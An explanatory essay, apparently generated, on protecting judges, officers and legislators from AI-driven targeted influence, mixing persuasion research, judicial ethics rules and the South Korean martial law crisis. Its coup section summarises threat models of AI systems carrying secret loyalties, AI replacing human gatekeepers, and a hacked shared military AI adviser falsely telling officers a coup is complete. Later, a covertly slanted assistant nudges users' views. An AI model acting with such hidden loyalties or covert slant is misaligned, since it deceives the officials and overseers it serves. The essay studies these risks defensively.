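# Insulating judges, officers and legislators from targeted AI-driven influence

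## The officials at issue and the ways AI can be used to influence them

Judges, military officers and legislators are among the few people who can stop an unlawful use of state power while it is under way. A court can strike down a decree, an officer can refuse an order, and a legislature can vote to end a state of emergency. A *gatekeeper* is an official whose consent, refusal or vote can enable or block a major use of state power.

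South Korea's martial law crisis involved legislators, officers and judges. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, and soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly. Kim (2026) recounted in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that legislators broke through and voted to repeal the measure, which forced the cabinet to lift it within hours. Won (2025) reported in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* that Yoon ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of the building. Officers had to decide whether to carry out that order, since such an order has no effect unless commanders pass it on and soldiers obey. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously upheld Yoon's impeachment, which removed him from office.

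Only a few officials act as gatekeepers for any one decision, and their names are usually public, so anyone planning an abuse of power has reason to approach them individually. *Targeted influence* is the use of information about a particular named official to try to change what that official decides. The practice is old, but it used to require skilled people and much time for each target. *Insulation* is any rule, procedure or norm that keeps improper influence from reaching or changing an official's decision. Most existing insulation dates from when targeted influence required that much skill and time.

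### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described the gravest version of the threat. They argued that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. This AI would surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, well beyond what existed when they wrote. They started from the premise that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can withhold cooperation and whose reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a check on power throughout history.

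The report names three ways in which AI could remove that check. One is *singular loyalty*, where a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Another is *secret loyalty*, where a system appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. For example, a company executive might have AI systems build a hidden loyalty into each new generation until systems with that loyalty reach the military. The last is *exclusive access*, where a few people control capabilities nobody else has.

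In this account, persuasion is one of several capabilities that exclusive access to AI would provide, alongside weapons design, planning and hacking. The main worry is that AI could replace the people whose agreement a coup now requires. Rules that shield officers from improper influence would not address this, because the robots replacing them would have no consent to withhold. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, published as *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said it was "a lot less clear" that a head of state could succeed through exclusive access alone. He expected such a leader to use AI advice mainly to get loyal systems installed across the government and the armed forces.

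Installing obedient AI systems in government still takes human approval. In one of Forethought's illustrative scenarios, a president fills the executive branch with such systems and pressures the judiciary into allowing it. The officials who must approve these steps may therefore matter most before automation, when they can still refuse steps that would later make their refusal irrelevant.

Military officers also matter in conventional coups. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson argued that most officers want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so plotters succeed when they create a shared expectation that the coup will succeed. He thought a tenth of the armed forces could be enough if the rest did not know one another's views. One tactic is to gather the senior commanders, announce that everyone present has already agreed, and see whether anyone objects.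 This can work even if no commander present shares the plotters' politics, as long as each misjudges what the others think. False information about colleagues may therefore help plotters more than any argument about the coup's merits.

### Argument

An outsider can influence a gatekeeper's decision in five ways: through argument, inducement, deception about who is speaking, pressure or threat, and the tools the official uses. AI affects some of these more than others, and researchers have measured its effect on argument best. Burtell and Woodside (2023) warned early, in *Artificial Influence*, that AI could deliver personalised persuasion at scale, and so shift persuasive power towards whoever has the money, data and expertise to use it.

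*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants from Prolific, an online research panel. Each participant considered one of two policies: raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, or in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Some chatted with a model that tried to persuade them, typically for seven turns. Others saw a placebo. In the first experiment, some of those assigned to the tuition question watched a human advocate's 30- to 60-second video. Participants gave their opinions immediately afterwards.

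On tuition, the models raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points over the placebo, against 13.5 points for the video. On the minimum wage, where the models argued against the increase, the average effect was 13.6 points. A campaign advertisement from an earlier study had managed about 5.9, after an adjustment for differences between the two groups of participants. In the second experiment the models argued against whatever the participant already believed:

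| Model | Average shift towards the model's side (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 |

The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is less certain than it looks, although it was similar on both issues. In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues recorded only one conversation in which a model declined to persuade, which matters for any rule that relies on developers to make their systems refuse. Part of the gap between the conversations and the advertising may come from the format, because a seven-turn exchange holds a person's attention for much longer than a one-minute video.

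The benchmark's participants were members of the public, so it does not measure effects on officials. A judge has read both sides' briefs, and a legislator has a party, a voting record and staff who will ask where a new opinion came from. Neither has an obvious reason to have a conversation with a stranger's chatbot.

There is little direct evidence on officials, and it is mixed. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, revisited an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated war crimes appeal. A sympathetic but legally irrelevant portrait of the defendant influenced the judges. A follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), covers a different experiment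 in which sympathy had no such effect on judges. Improper appeals can evidently sway officials, but these studies don't show how much an AI system would influence them.

Tailoring an argument to its target adds less persuasive power than people tend to assume. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in which some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some conditions demographic and political details as well. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method added more than one. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) briefly reviews the wider literature, where results are mixed. Some studies found clear gains from tailored messages, while other large studies found little advantage over a strong generic prompt. None of these studies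 tested a dossier compiled on a single judge over months, but they suggest that such a dossier would be more useful for finding a bribe or a threat than for improving an argument.

Interaction matters more. In the same experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message, and 36 to 42 percent of its effect remained a month later. An AI system could converse with every member of a legislature at once, which a human advocate cannot do.

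Influencing a gatekeeper also means getting them to act, not only changing their opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models urged British adults to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing appeared mainly among people who already supported the cause. Signing a petition is easy and carries almost no risk, whereas an officer who joins a coup may be killed, so the size of the effect does not carry over to coups, though the pattern might. If it does, a plotter who can identify sympathetic officers would not need to convert hostile ones.

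### Inducement and pressure

An *inducement* is a benefit offered or a threat made to change a decision, as distinct from an argument about the decision's merits. Benefits and threats call for different defences.

AI makes it easier to find out what benefits an official might want. A system that reads financial disclosures, company records and old speeches can suggest which official has debts, or whose spouse needs a contract. Forethought also expects that advanced AI could advise a power-seeker on which deals and alliances to make. But someone still has to provide the money or the post, and the official has to accept it, usually in a form that leaves a record. Rules on gifts and private interests may therefore remain more effective against this kind of influence than rules that depend on detecting the approach.

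Pressure follows a similar pattern, except that governments have an advantage. According to Won, Yoon attempted to track the whereabouts of judges and politicians during the martial law crisis. Such tracking has always needed staff, but AI can take over much of the searching and watching. Forethought adds that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, so cheap AI labour could let them enforce the law selectively against opponents. A judge could face a tax inquiry or a series of lawsuits, each lawful on its face. A private person can use AI to find a judge's home address, but still needs someone able and willing to carry out a threat, whereas governments already have such people.

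### Deception about who is speaking

Deception misrepresents who sent a message, as with a forged instruction from a superior or an email that seems to come from a colleague. Tailoring probably helps more here than in the other four routes, because a false identity has to fit what the target knows. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes 17,916 deceptive emails that five language models produced from people's public social media data. No team of human writers could produce that many at a comparable cost.

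AI can also impersonate a crowd. Burtell and Woodside pointed out that people misjudge how popular ideas are and tend to conform to the views around them, so automated impersonators could shift opinion by faking support. AI-written letters to legislators from invented constituents are one example. Among officers, faked support could create the false impression of unanimity that a coup depends on. Checking a message through a second channel remains as useful as it was before AI. An officer who phones the supposed sender on a known number will expose a forged message, however well it is written.

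### Influence through an official's own tools

The remaining way to influence officials is through the AI assistants their staff use, which requires no contact with the officials themselves. A judge's clerk or a general's staff may use an assistant to summarise documents and compare options, and whoever controls the assistant can slant its output.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a slanted assistant in ordinary use. They built a chatbot platform, gave participants four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the argument fit naturally into the conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations,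 or about one percentage point when the researchers treated support as a vote. A single open attempt to persuade a different group at the end moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect grew over time, which counts against the idea that persistence alone will change people's minds.

Part of the explanation is that the assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten participants in the covert group never encountered the subject. Participants in that group also rated the assistant as somewhat more biased than others did, so the slant was at least partly noticeable.

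These results are less reassuring about officials than about the general public, because a clerk who asks for a summary of the briefs in a case has already raised the subject, and will do so again the next day. In an additional test closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favoured it. Participants' opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, with 0.101 still present three weeks later. That is about half the effect of open persuasion, and participants had no particular reason to argue with the assistant.

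Someone who compromises a shared AI tool can also influence many gatekeepers at once. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most military personnel rely on the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack it so that it tells everyone that a coup has broad support and is already complete. The hackers mislead their colleagues through a source those colleagues trust, without arguing with them or bribing them.

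### Matching routes to safeguards

Few safeguards address more than two of the five routes. Limits that a *provider* (the company that develops or operates an AI system and sets its rules of use) places on its own systems could in principle apply to all five, but only if the person seeking influence depends on that provider.

| Route | Safeguards meant to close it |
|---|---|
| Argument | Rules on private contact with judges; registers of lobbying and foreign influence; group decisions |
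| Inducement by benefit | Conflict-of-interest, gift and disclosure rules; judges' duty to step aside; security vetting |
| Deception about who is speaking | Proof of identity for callers and correspondents; protection of officials' personal data |
| Pressure or threat | Protection of officials' personal data; independence of courts and agencies; the duty to refuse unlawful orders |
| Influence through an official's tools | Rules on the AI assistants that officials use; human review of what the assistants produce |

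## Improper influence, legitimate persuasion and democratic responsiveness

Every safeguard depends on distinguishing improper influence from legitimate attempts to persuade officials. No single test works for judges, officers and legislators, because their offices require them to act on different kinds of reasons. A farmer who phones a senator the night before a vote is taking part in democracy, but making much the same call to a judge the night before a ruling would be interfering with a trial.

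*Improper influence* is influence that changes an official's decision by means, or for reasons, that the office rules out.

| Office | Reasons that should decide the matter | Who may supply them |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The law and the evidence in the case | The parties, each able to answer the other |
| Legislator | The merits of a measure, and constituents' interests and opinions | Anyone |
| Military officer | Lawful orders, and whether an order is lawful | Superiors and military lawyers |

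Bribes, threats and lies are improper ways to influence judges, military officers or legislators, but the limits on honest argument differ among them. A private message to a judge about a case is improper even if it is true, because the other side cannot answer it. Appeals to party loyalty are routine in a legislature, but an officer who acts on one has taken a side in a political choice that the armed forces should leave to voters.

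### The argument for insulation

The case for more insulation has three premises: officials should decide for reasons proper to their office, some influence does not work through such reasons, and AI makes that kind of influence cheaper. The conclusion is that officials should have stronger barriers around them.

That conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that higher barriers would keep out more improper influence than legitimate communication. This is plausible for judges, who already hear outside argument mainly through formal procedure, but much less so for legislators, whose job includes listening to the public.

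### Trustees and delegates

The first premise is hardest to apply to legislators, because people disagree about which reasons are proper for them. On the *delegate* view, representatives should do what their constituents want. On the *trustee* view, they should use their own judgment about the public good.

The Anglo-Irish statesman Edmund Burke gave the classic statement of the trustee view in 1774, after winning a seat in Parliament. In his *Speech to the electors of Bristol*, he said that a representative owes voters his judgment, and "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to ..." According to the text in The Founders' Constitution, a collection of historical documents, Burke also said that if local voters formed a hasty opinion plainly opposed to the good of the rest of the country, their member should not try to put it into effect.

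According to an editor's note to *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke had so annoyed Bristol's voters by 1780 that he clearly could not win again. He withdrew and accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. This is an awkward precedent for shielding legislators from the public, because Burke's independence from the voters left him dependent on a lord.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin took a middle position in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She argued that representatives must use their own judgment to act in their constituents' interest, but must also remain responsive to them. Representatives who are persistently at odds with their constituents' wishes owe them a good explanation. Her view allows for protecting legislators from deception and bribery, but not for cutting them off from the public.

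How much responsiveness depends on day-to-day contact is partly an empirical question. Matsusaka (2025) compared legislators' votes on laws with their constituents' votes on the same laws in state referendums. The evidence generally fitted the theory that voters get representation by choosing legislators who share their ideology, and gave little support to the theory that legislators follow voters to win re-election. If that is right, a legislator who hears less from constituents may still vote much as they would wish, at least on issues where ideology is a good guide to their views.

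Legislators can also influence their constituents. In field experiments by Broockman and Butler, reported in *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, state legislators wrote to constituents who disagreed with them on an issue, and the letters moved constituents' opinions towards the legislator's own. A trustee can therefore try to change public opinion rather than just ignore it, but only if legislators and the public can still communicate.

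### Persuasion, manipulation and inducement

The second premise holds that some influence works by means other than proper reasons. Philosophers often distinguish three kinds of influence by their effect on the target's decision-making. *Persuasion* appeals openly to a person's capacity to weigh reasons. *Coercion* leaves the victim only one acceptable option, but the victim understands what is happening. *Manipulation*, on one prominent view, steers a decision in a way the target does not notice or understand, usually by exploiting a weakness.

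On this view, someone can manipulate a person using only true statements. Suppose someone learns that an officer feels guilty about a past operation, and arranges for accurate reports about civilian deaths to appear in the officer's news feed before a difficult order arrives. The officer has formed no false beliefs, but someone else has covertly shaped the decision. Targeting makes manipulation more effective, because exploiting a weakness requires knowing what it is, but manipulation can also happen without targeting.

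Other philosophers reply that manipulation can happen in the open, as with a blatant guilt trip. One alternative defines it as careless influence, where the manipulator does not care whether the method helps the target see good reasons. This definition would cover a chatbot whose developer optimised it only to change minds, even if the chatbot announced that purpose.

Neither definition is enough for public officials, because a bribe need not be manipulative. A legislator offered $50,000 for a vote understands the offer and can weigh it rationally, but the money has nothing to do with the merits of the bill. Rules for officials therefore have to exclude inducements as well as manipulation, and disclosing an inducement to the official does not make it legitimate.

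### Corruption without corrupt officials

Some influence distorts an institution even though no official has done anything obviously wrong. *Theories of Institutional Corruption* (Thompson, 2018) contrasts this with individual corruption such as bribery, where an official gains personally and both sides intend an exchange. In *institutional corruption*, the gain helps the official do the job, as a campaign contribution does, and the official usually gives access in return rather than a particular decision. The connection between the gain and what the official gives tends to undermine legitimate procedures, whatever anyone's motives.

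Thompson's standard example is the Keating Five, five US senators who intervened with regulators to help Charles Keating, a savings-and-loan businessman and donor to their campaigns. Legislators are supposed to raise campaign money and help constituents, and at least some of the five did not seem to have typically corrupt motives. But Thompson argued that such conduct can damage democracy as much as bribery does.

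*Institutional Corruption Defined* (2013), by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, defines institutional corruption as systematic, strategic and legal influence that diverts an institution from its purpose or weakens its ability to achieve it. Lessig compared the effect to a magnet pulling a compass needle away from north. The influence need not involve money, and he suggested that ideology within a judiciary could qualify.

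These theories have critics. The philosopher Seumas Miller, whose work Thompson reviews, held that corruption typically requires someone who knew or should have known better, and that decline without such a person is better called corrosion. Others ask who decides an institution's purpose. This objection is strong here because a government that wants to silence its critics could claim that their letters to legislators divert the legislature from its purpose. Thompson's focus on procedures is therefore safer than Lessig's focus on purposes, although people also disagree about which procedures are legitimate.

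### Lobbying as a subsidy

Lobbying is the main way organised interests reach legislators, but lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them rather than on changing minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by treating lobbying as free labour. Legislators care about more issues than they have time for, and a lobbyist offers research, political intelligence and drafting help on one of them.

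Their model shows why allies make the best targets. Suppose an hour of work achieves the same amount on any issue, and a lobbyist gives a legislator's office ten hours of research on clean air. If the office devotes 40 percent of its time to clean air, the gift adds four hours of work on that issue, and staff move the other six hours to other issues. If the office devotes only 5 percent, the gift adds half an hour. Where the lobbyist's help depends on how much work the office puts in, the office has a reason to shift its own time towards clean air, so less of the help frees up time for other constituents.

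In this model, groups that can afford to help legislators get more of their attention, even though nobody sells a vote or changes an opinion and legislators can sincerely say that lobbyists help them do their jobs. Hall and Deardorff concluded that representation is "compromised without individual representatives being compromised". According to a passage by the journalist Matt Yglesias, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011), Lessig drew a harsher lesson from the same model: legislators end up spending their time on the parts of their agenda that wealthy interests share.

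Hall and Deardorff expected lobbyists to use direct lobbying to change a legislator's position only when the legislator has a weak preference, a public vote is likely to settle the matter, and the outcome is in doubt. They thought this combination was uncommon in normal lawmaking. A close vote on emergency powers would meet the last two conditions, and anyone trying to swing it would only need to find the members with weak preferences. Evidence that lobbyists rarely change votes is therefore less reassuring about a crisis than about an ordinary session.

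### What AI makes cheaper

The third premise is true but incomplete, because AI makes legitimate influence cheaper too. Felix Simon, a researcher on AI and news, argued in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that conversational AI persuades mostly by producing dense, compelling arguments. Persuasion is supposed to involve giving people information and arguments. But Simon added that some of the most persuasive models in the experiments were among the least accurate. A legislator facing a dozen plausible statistics may not have time to discover that three are false.

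Simon was writing about voters, and several of his reasons for doubting large effects apply differently to officials. He pointed out that messages must compete for attention and that participants in experiments were paid to talk to the AI models. Legislators have limited attention too, but their staff are paid to read incoming messages.

AI also cuts the cost of the subsidy that Hall and Deardorff described. A tenants' association that cannot afford a policy analyst can use it to produce a competent briefing on a housing bill. Wealthy groups can produce more briefings, so the gap may not close. But a rule against AI-written submissions would hurt the association more than a trade body with a staff of lawyers.

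### The case against higher barriers

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government for a redress of grievances, and it makes no exception for petitions written with help. But in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not oblige policymakers to listen or respond. A legislator may therefore filter an inbox, though a law forbidding citizens to send certain arguments would be much harder to defend.

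Experimental evidence suggests that hearing from the public changes how legislators vote. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in 2008. They sent district-level results to a randomly chosen half of the legislature. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with opinion in their districts. Because the half was chosen at random, the information probably caused the difference, although the experiment covered only one session in one state.

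Legislators seem to need information about what their constituents want. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) surveyed 3,765 politicians and found that state legislative politicians from both parties greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies.

Supplying the information does not always work, however. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard of constituent opinion. Only 11 percent opened it in the first of two experiments and 2.3 percent in the second, and those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' views afterwards. The results may differ from Butler and Nickerson's because the New Mexico legislators received results about proposals they were about to vote on,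 while those in Kalla and Porter's study had to look up the information themselves. Butler and Nickerson also looked at votes, whereas Kalla and Porter looked at perceptions.

If accurate polling can change legislators' votes, as the New Mexico result suggests, a convincing forgery might change them too. Legislatures therefore have reason to check where constituent opinion comes from, but if they discounted all of it, they would lose the benefit that Butler and Nickerson found.

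Information from outside may even make legislators better gatekeepers. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators’ support for undemocratic practices* (Druckman, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found that legislators given a more accurate picture of the other party's supporters became less willing to back undemocratic conduct. Cutting legislators off from strangers could leave their misperceptions uncorrected.

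Insulation also tends to favour insiders. Hall and Deardorff noted that lobbyists often come from the same institutions as the people they lobby, and that legislators' offices call on friendly lobbyists for help. A filter that blocks unknown senders leaves those relationships intact and removes the insiders' competition. A rule meant to prevent *capture*, in which an official reliably decides as an outside party wishes, could therefore make capture by established interests easier.

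These objections apply mainly to restrictions on who may speak to legislators. They are much weaker against bans on bribery, identity checks or rules that make contacts public. The public also has a weaker claim to be heard by judges than by legislators, because one citizen's private communication with a judge can deny another a fair hearing.

### One argument sent to three officials

Suppose a president issues an emergency decree, and an opponent has an AI system write an argument that the decree is unlawful, tailored to the recipient's known values. Every statement in the argument is accurate. In the open version, the opponent signs and publishes the argument and discloses the tailoring. In the secret version, the opponent sends it only to the recipient and hides both who sent it and the use of a profile.

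A judge may properly consider the open version if the sender files it as a brief that both sides receive. Lawyers already study a judge's past opinions and choose their arguments accordingly. Publishing the argument in a newspaper and emailing the judge a copy would not be enough, since the parties might never learn that the judge had read it. The secret version is improper even though it is accurate, because an argument can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the precedent that defeats it, which opposing counsel would have pointed out.

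Openly sending a legislator a tailored argument is ordinary petitioning. Doing it secretly is harder to judge. Privacy alone is not wrong, since constituents write to their representatives in confidence and a whistleblower may have to. Legislators also expect advocates to choose the points most likely to appeal to them. Concealing the sender is more serious, because the legislator cannot take the source into account. A legislator would read the same argument differently if it came from a local teacher, a defence contractor or a foreign government. The argument may still be sound, and a legislator who checks it independently can vote on its merits.

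An officer can learn from the open version that an order under the decree may be unlawful, which officers have to consider. But the tailored parts might appeal to the officer's religion or dislike of the president, neither of which bears on whether the order is lawful. The officer should take the legal point to a military lawyer and disregard the rest.

The secret version puts the officer in a worse position, because the officer cannot tell what colleagues have received or who is trying to coordinate them. Someone promoting a coup could send an equally private and well-tailored message, so a norm that let officers act on anonymous arguments in a good cause would also help plotters. Sometimes the warning will be true and urgent, for instance that elected legislators are inside a building that soldiers have orders to clear. Even then, the officer should treat the message as a reason to check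 the facts through a trusted channel before carrying out the order.

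## Private contact with judges and the duty to step aside

Judges already face tighter limits on private contact than legislators or officers do. Judicial ethics rules forbid most *ex parte communications*, which are communications to a judge about a case that the other parties do not see and cannot answer. These rules are meant to keep improper influence from reaching a judge. *Recusal*, a judge's withdrawal from a case because of an interest, relationship or appearance of bias, protects the case when such influence may already have reached the judge.

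### The ban on ex parte communication

Most US states base their judicial ethics rules on a Model Code from the American Bar Association, a national organisation of lawyers. The code's *Rule 2.9* forbids a judge to start, allow or consider ex parte communications, or other communications made to the judge without the parties or their lawyers present, about a case that is before the court or soon will be. The *Comment on Rule 2.9* extends the ban to communications with law teachers and anyone else who is not taking part in the case, even if they mean well. Because the duty falls on the judge, the rule can work even when nobody can identify or punish the sender.

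There are five exceptions:

| Permitted contact | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, administration or an emergency | Nothing about the substance of the case; no party gains an advantage; the judge promptly tells the other parties and lets them respond |
| Written advice on the law from a disinterested expert | The judge names the expert and the subject in advance; the parties may object and may respond to the advice |
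| Consulting court staff or other judges | The judge makes reasonable efforts to avoid facts outside the record, and still decides personally |
| Separate settlement talks with each side | The parties consent |
| Contact that a law expressly authorises | One example is a drug court, where judges may deal directly with treatment providers |

A judge who inadvertently receives a message about the substance of a case must promptly tell the parties what it contained and let them respond. *Judicial Ex Parte Communication Laws and Policies* (2017) describes a wave of emails to judges on the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, who were considering whether to reinstate one of President Trump's executive orders. The court's IT staff built a filter for partisan messages about the case, but many had already arrived, and the clerk sent all the parties a notice about them.

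A New York case shows the harm when a judge does not disclose private contacts. According to *Ex Parte Communications*, a teaching sheet from the National Center for State Courts, two sources privately told a judge named Curran that a defendant had violated an order of protection. Curran did not disclose this, repeated the claim as fact in a pre-trial conference, and raised it again when accepting a plea agreement and sentencing the defendant. The state's judicial conduct commission publicly admonished Curran in 2017.

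Rule 2.9 also forbids judges to investigate the facts of a case themselves, online or otherwise. They may consider only the evidence presented and facts open to *judicial notice*, meaning facts so well established that nobody needs to prove them. A judge who looks up a defendant online may read a false page that neither side knows to challenge. Someone who expects the search could write that page, and AI makes it easy to produce a dozen others that seem to confirm it.

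European human rights law protects the same interest by giving the parties a right to reply. At Belgium's Court of Cassation, a state law officer used to give an opinion at the end of the hearing and then join the judges' private deliberations. In *Vermeulen v. Belgium* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that, although the officer was independent of both sides, this violated the right to a fair trial because the parties could not reply to the opinion.

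The American rule works fairly well for AI-written messages because it applies whether a person or a machine wrote them. Volume is a bigger problem, since court staff could not summarise ten thousand differently worded emails for the parties, although a general notice like the Fourth Circuit's would at least reveal the campaign. The rule also works only if the judge recognises an attempt to influence them. An email that appears to come from a fellow judge would seem to fall under the exception for consulting colleagues, and an article promoted in a judge's news feed may not mention the case its sponsor has in mind.

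### When a judge must step aside

Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 2.11*, judges must withdraw from any case in which someone might reasonably question their impartiality. Every state's code contains a similar requirement, according to a law review article by Abramson. Rule 2.11 also lists specific grounds, including personal bias, a close relative's involvement, an economic interest in a party, earlier work on the case as a lawyer, and campaign contributions above a limit that each state sets. The duty applies even if no party asks the judge to withdraw. The *Comment on Rule 2.11* adds that a judge should disclose anything the parties might reasonably consider relevant, even if the judge sees no reason to step aside.

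Section 455 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, which governs federal judges, uses the same general test as the Model Code but is stricter about money. The Model Code ignores trivial holdings, whereas under Section 455 a financial interest counts "however small", so a single share in a party is enough to disqualify a judge. Shares held through a mutual fund generally do not count. The Model Code lets the parties waive any ground except personal bias, but federal judges may not accept a waiver of any of the listed grounds. A federal judge who discovers a financial interest after spending substantial time on a case can sometimes sell it and continue.

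Judges did not always follow the rule, despite its strict wording. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that 131 federal judges had heard 685 cases since 2010 involving companies in which they or their families held shares. Some of the judges said the courts' conflict-checking software had failed to flag conflicts because company names were misspelled. The finding shows that reporters with the right data could find conflicts the judges had missed or ignored, though it does not establish that the shareholdings changed any ruling.

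Congress responded with the Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act of 2022. It requires the judiciary to publish judges' financial disclosures in a searchable online database, and requires judges to report securities trades over $1,000 within 45 days. The database makes it easier for litigants to check for conflicts, and also easier for anyone to compile a profile of a judge.

### Judges who rule on their own recusal

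A party who wants a judge to step aside often has to ask that same judge. *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009), a US Supreme Court ruling published on the legal website Justia, describes an extreme case. In 2002 a West Virginia jury awarded Hugh Caperton and his companies $50 million in damages against the coal company A. T. Massey. Before the appeal, Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat on the state's highest court, three times what Benjamin's own campaign committee spent.

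Benjamin won the election, refused three times to withdraw from the case, and twice joined a 3–2 majority that overturned the award. Between the two decisions, two of his colleagues stepped aside, one after photographs emerged of him on holiday with Blankenship. Benjamin, by then acting chief justice, chose their replacements.

The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, required Benjamin to withdraw. The majority asked whether an average judge in his position was likely to be neutral, without deciding whether Benjamin was actually biased. It considered the relative size of Blankenship's spending, its apparent effect on the election, and its timing. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that judges examine their own motives in private, where others cannot easily review the result, so objective rules are needed to guard against a judge who "simply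 misreads or misapprehends the real motives at work". His argument is stronger when persuasion is covert, because judges cannot report an influence they did not notice.

*Caperton* sets only a minimum standard for recusal, and the majority expected courts to apply it rarely. Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that a "probability of bias" was too vague to guide judges. The test also depends on visible facts, such as campaign spending. If someone secretly profiled a judge and sent the judge well-chosen messages for a year, the losing party would have no facts to cite in a recusal motion.

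The U.S. Supreme Court had no ethics code until it adopted its *Code of Conduct for Justices* in November 2023. The code mostly restates principles that the Justices said they already followed, including the ban on ex parte communication. Under the code, a Justice should withdraw when an unbiased and reasonable person who knew all the relevant circumstances would doubt the Justice's fairness. But it creates no body to investigate complaints or review a refusal to withdraw. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Adopts a Code of Conduct* notes that the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act, the disciplinary law for other federal judges, does not cover the Justices. Justice Elena Kagan soon cited the new code when she chose to step aside from a case, as Ratnaswamy reported in *Justice Kagan Recuses from a Case* (2024).

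Making recusal easier would also create a risk, because an attacker may only need to remove a judge from a case. Lower courts can substitute another judge, and the attacker cannot choose the replacement if the court assigns cases at random. At the Supreme Court, however, nobody can replace a Justice. According to the commentary to the 2023 code, a party needs five votes to overturn a lower court's judgment, so an absent Justice has the same effect as a vote against that party. Someone who wanted to preserve the judgment could therefore gain by inventing a conflict of interest or provoking a Justice with a campaign of abuse.

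Existing law offers some protection. The Supreme Court has held that not every attack on a judge is grounds for disqualification, and a false rumour should not trouble an observer who knows all the relevant circumstances. The *rule of necessity* also allows a judge to sit despite a conflict when no other judge is available.

### Economics courses for judges

Contact and recusal rules apply to particular cases, so they do little about attempts to change how judges think about a whole area of law. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, studied a lawful example, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges. From 1976 to 1998 the institute gave judges an intensive course lasting at least two weeks, paid for a beachside hotel and invited their families. Corporations and pro-business foundations provided substantial funding. The founder, Henry Manne, recalled that he wrote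 to eleven major corporations, stressing antitrust law in his appeal, and that ten of them each sent $10,000 within weeks. By 1990 about 40 percent of federal judges had attended.

The study used a difference-in-differences design, comparing how each judge's decisions changed after the course with changes among judges on the same court who attended at other times. It excluded judges who never attended, because their decisions had been following a different trend.

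Two things make it plausible that the course caused the changes. Courts assign most cases at random, so the judges who attended did not simply receive different cases. For about a decade the course also had more applicants than places, and Manne admitted judges in order of application, so the year a judge attended depended partly on the queue.

The October 2024 manuscript gives these estimates for the first five or six years after attendance. The ranges are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from its standard errors:

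| Outcome | Estimated change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in appeal court opinions | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| Appeal judges' votes against labour and environmental regulators | +15.7 percentage points | 3 to 29 |
| Trial judges' use of prison sentences | +6.1 percentage points | 1 to 12 |
| Length of sentences | +19.6 percent | 0 to 43 |

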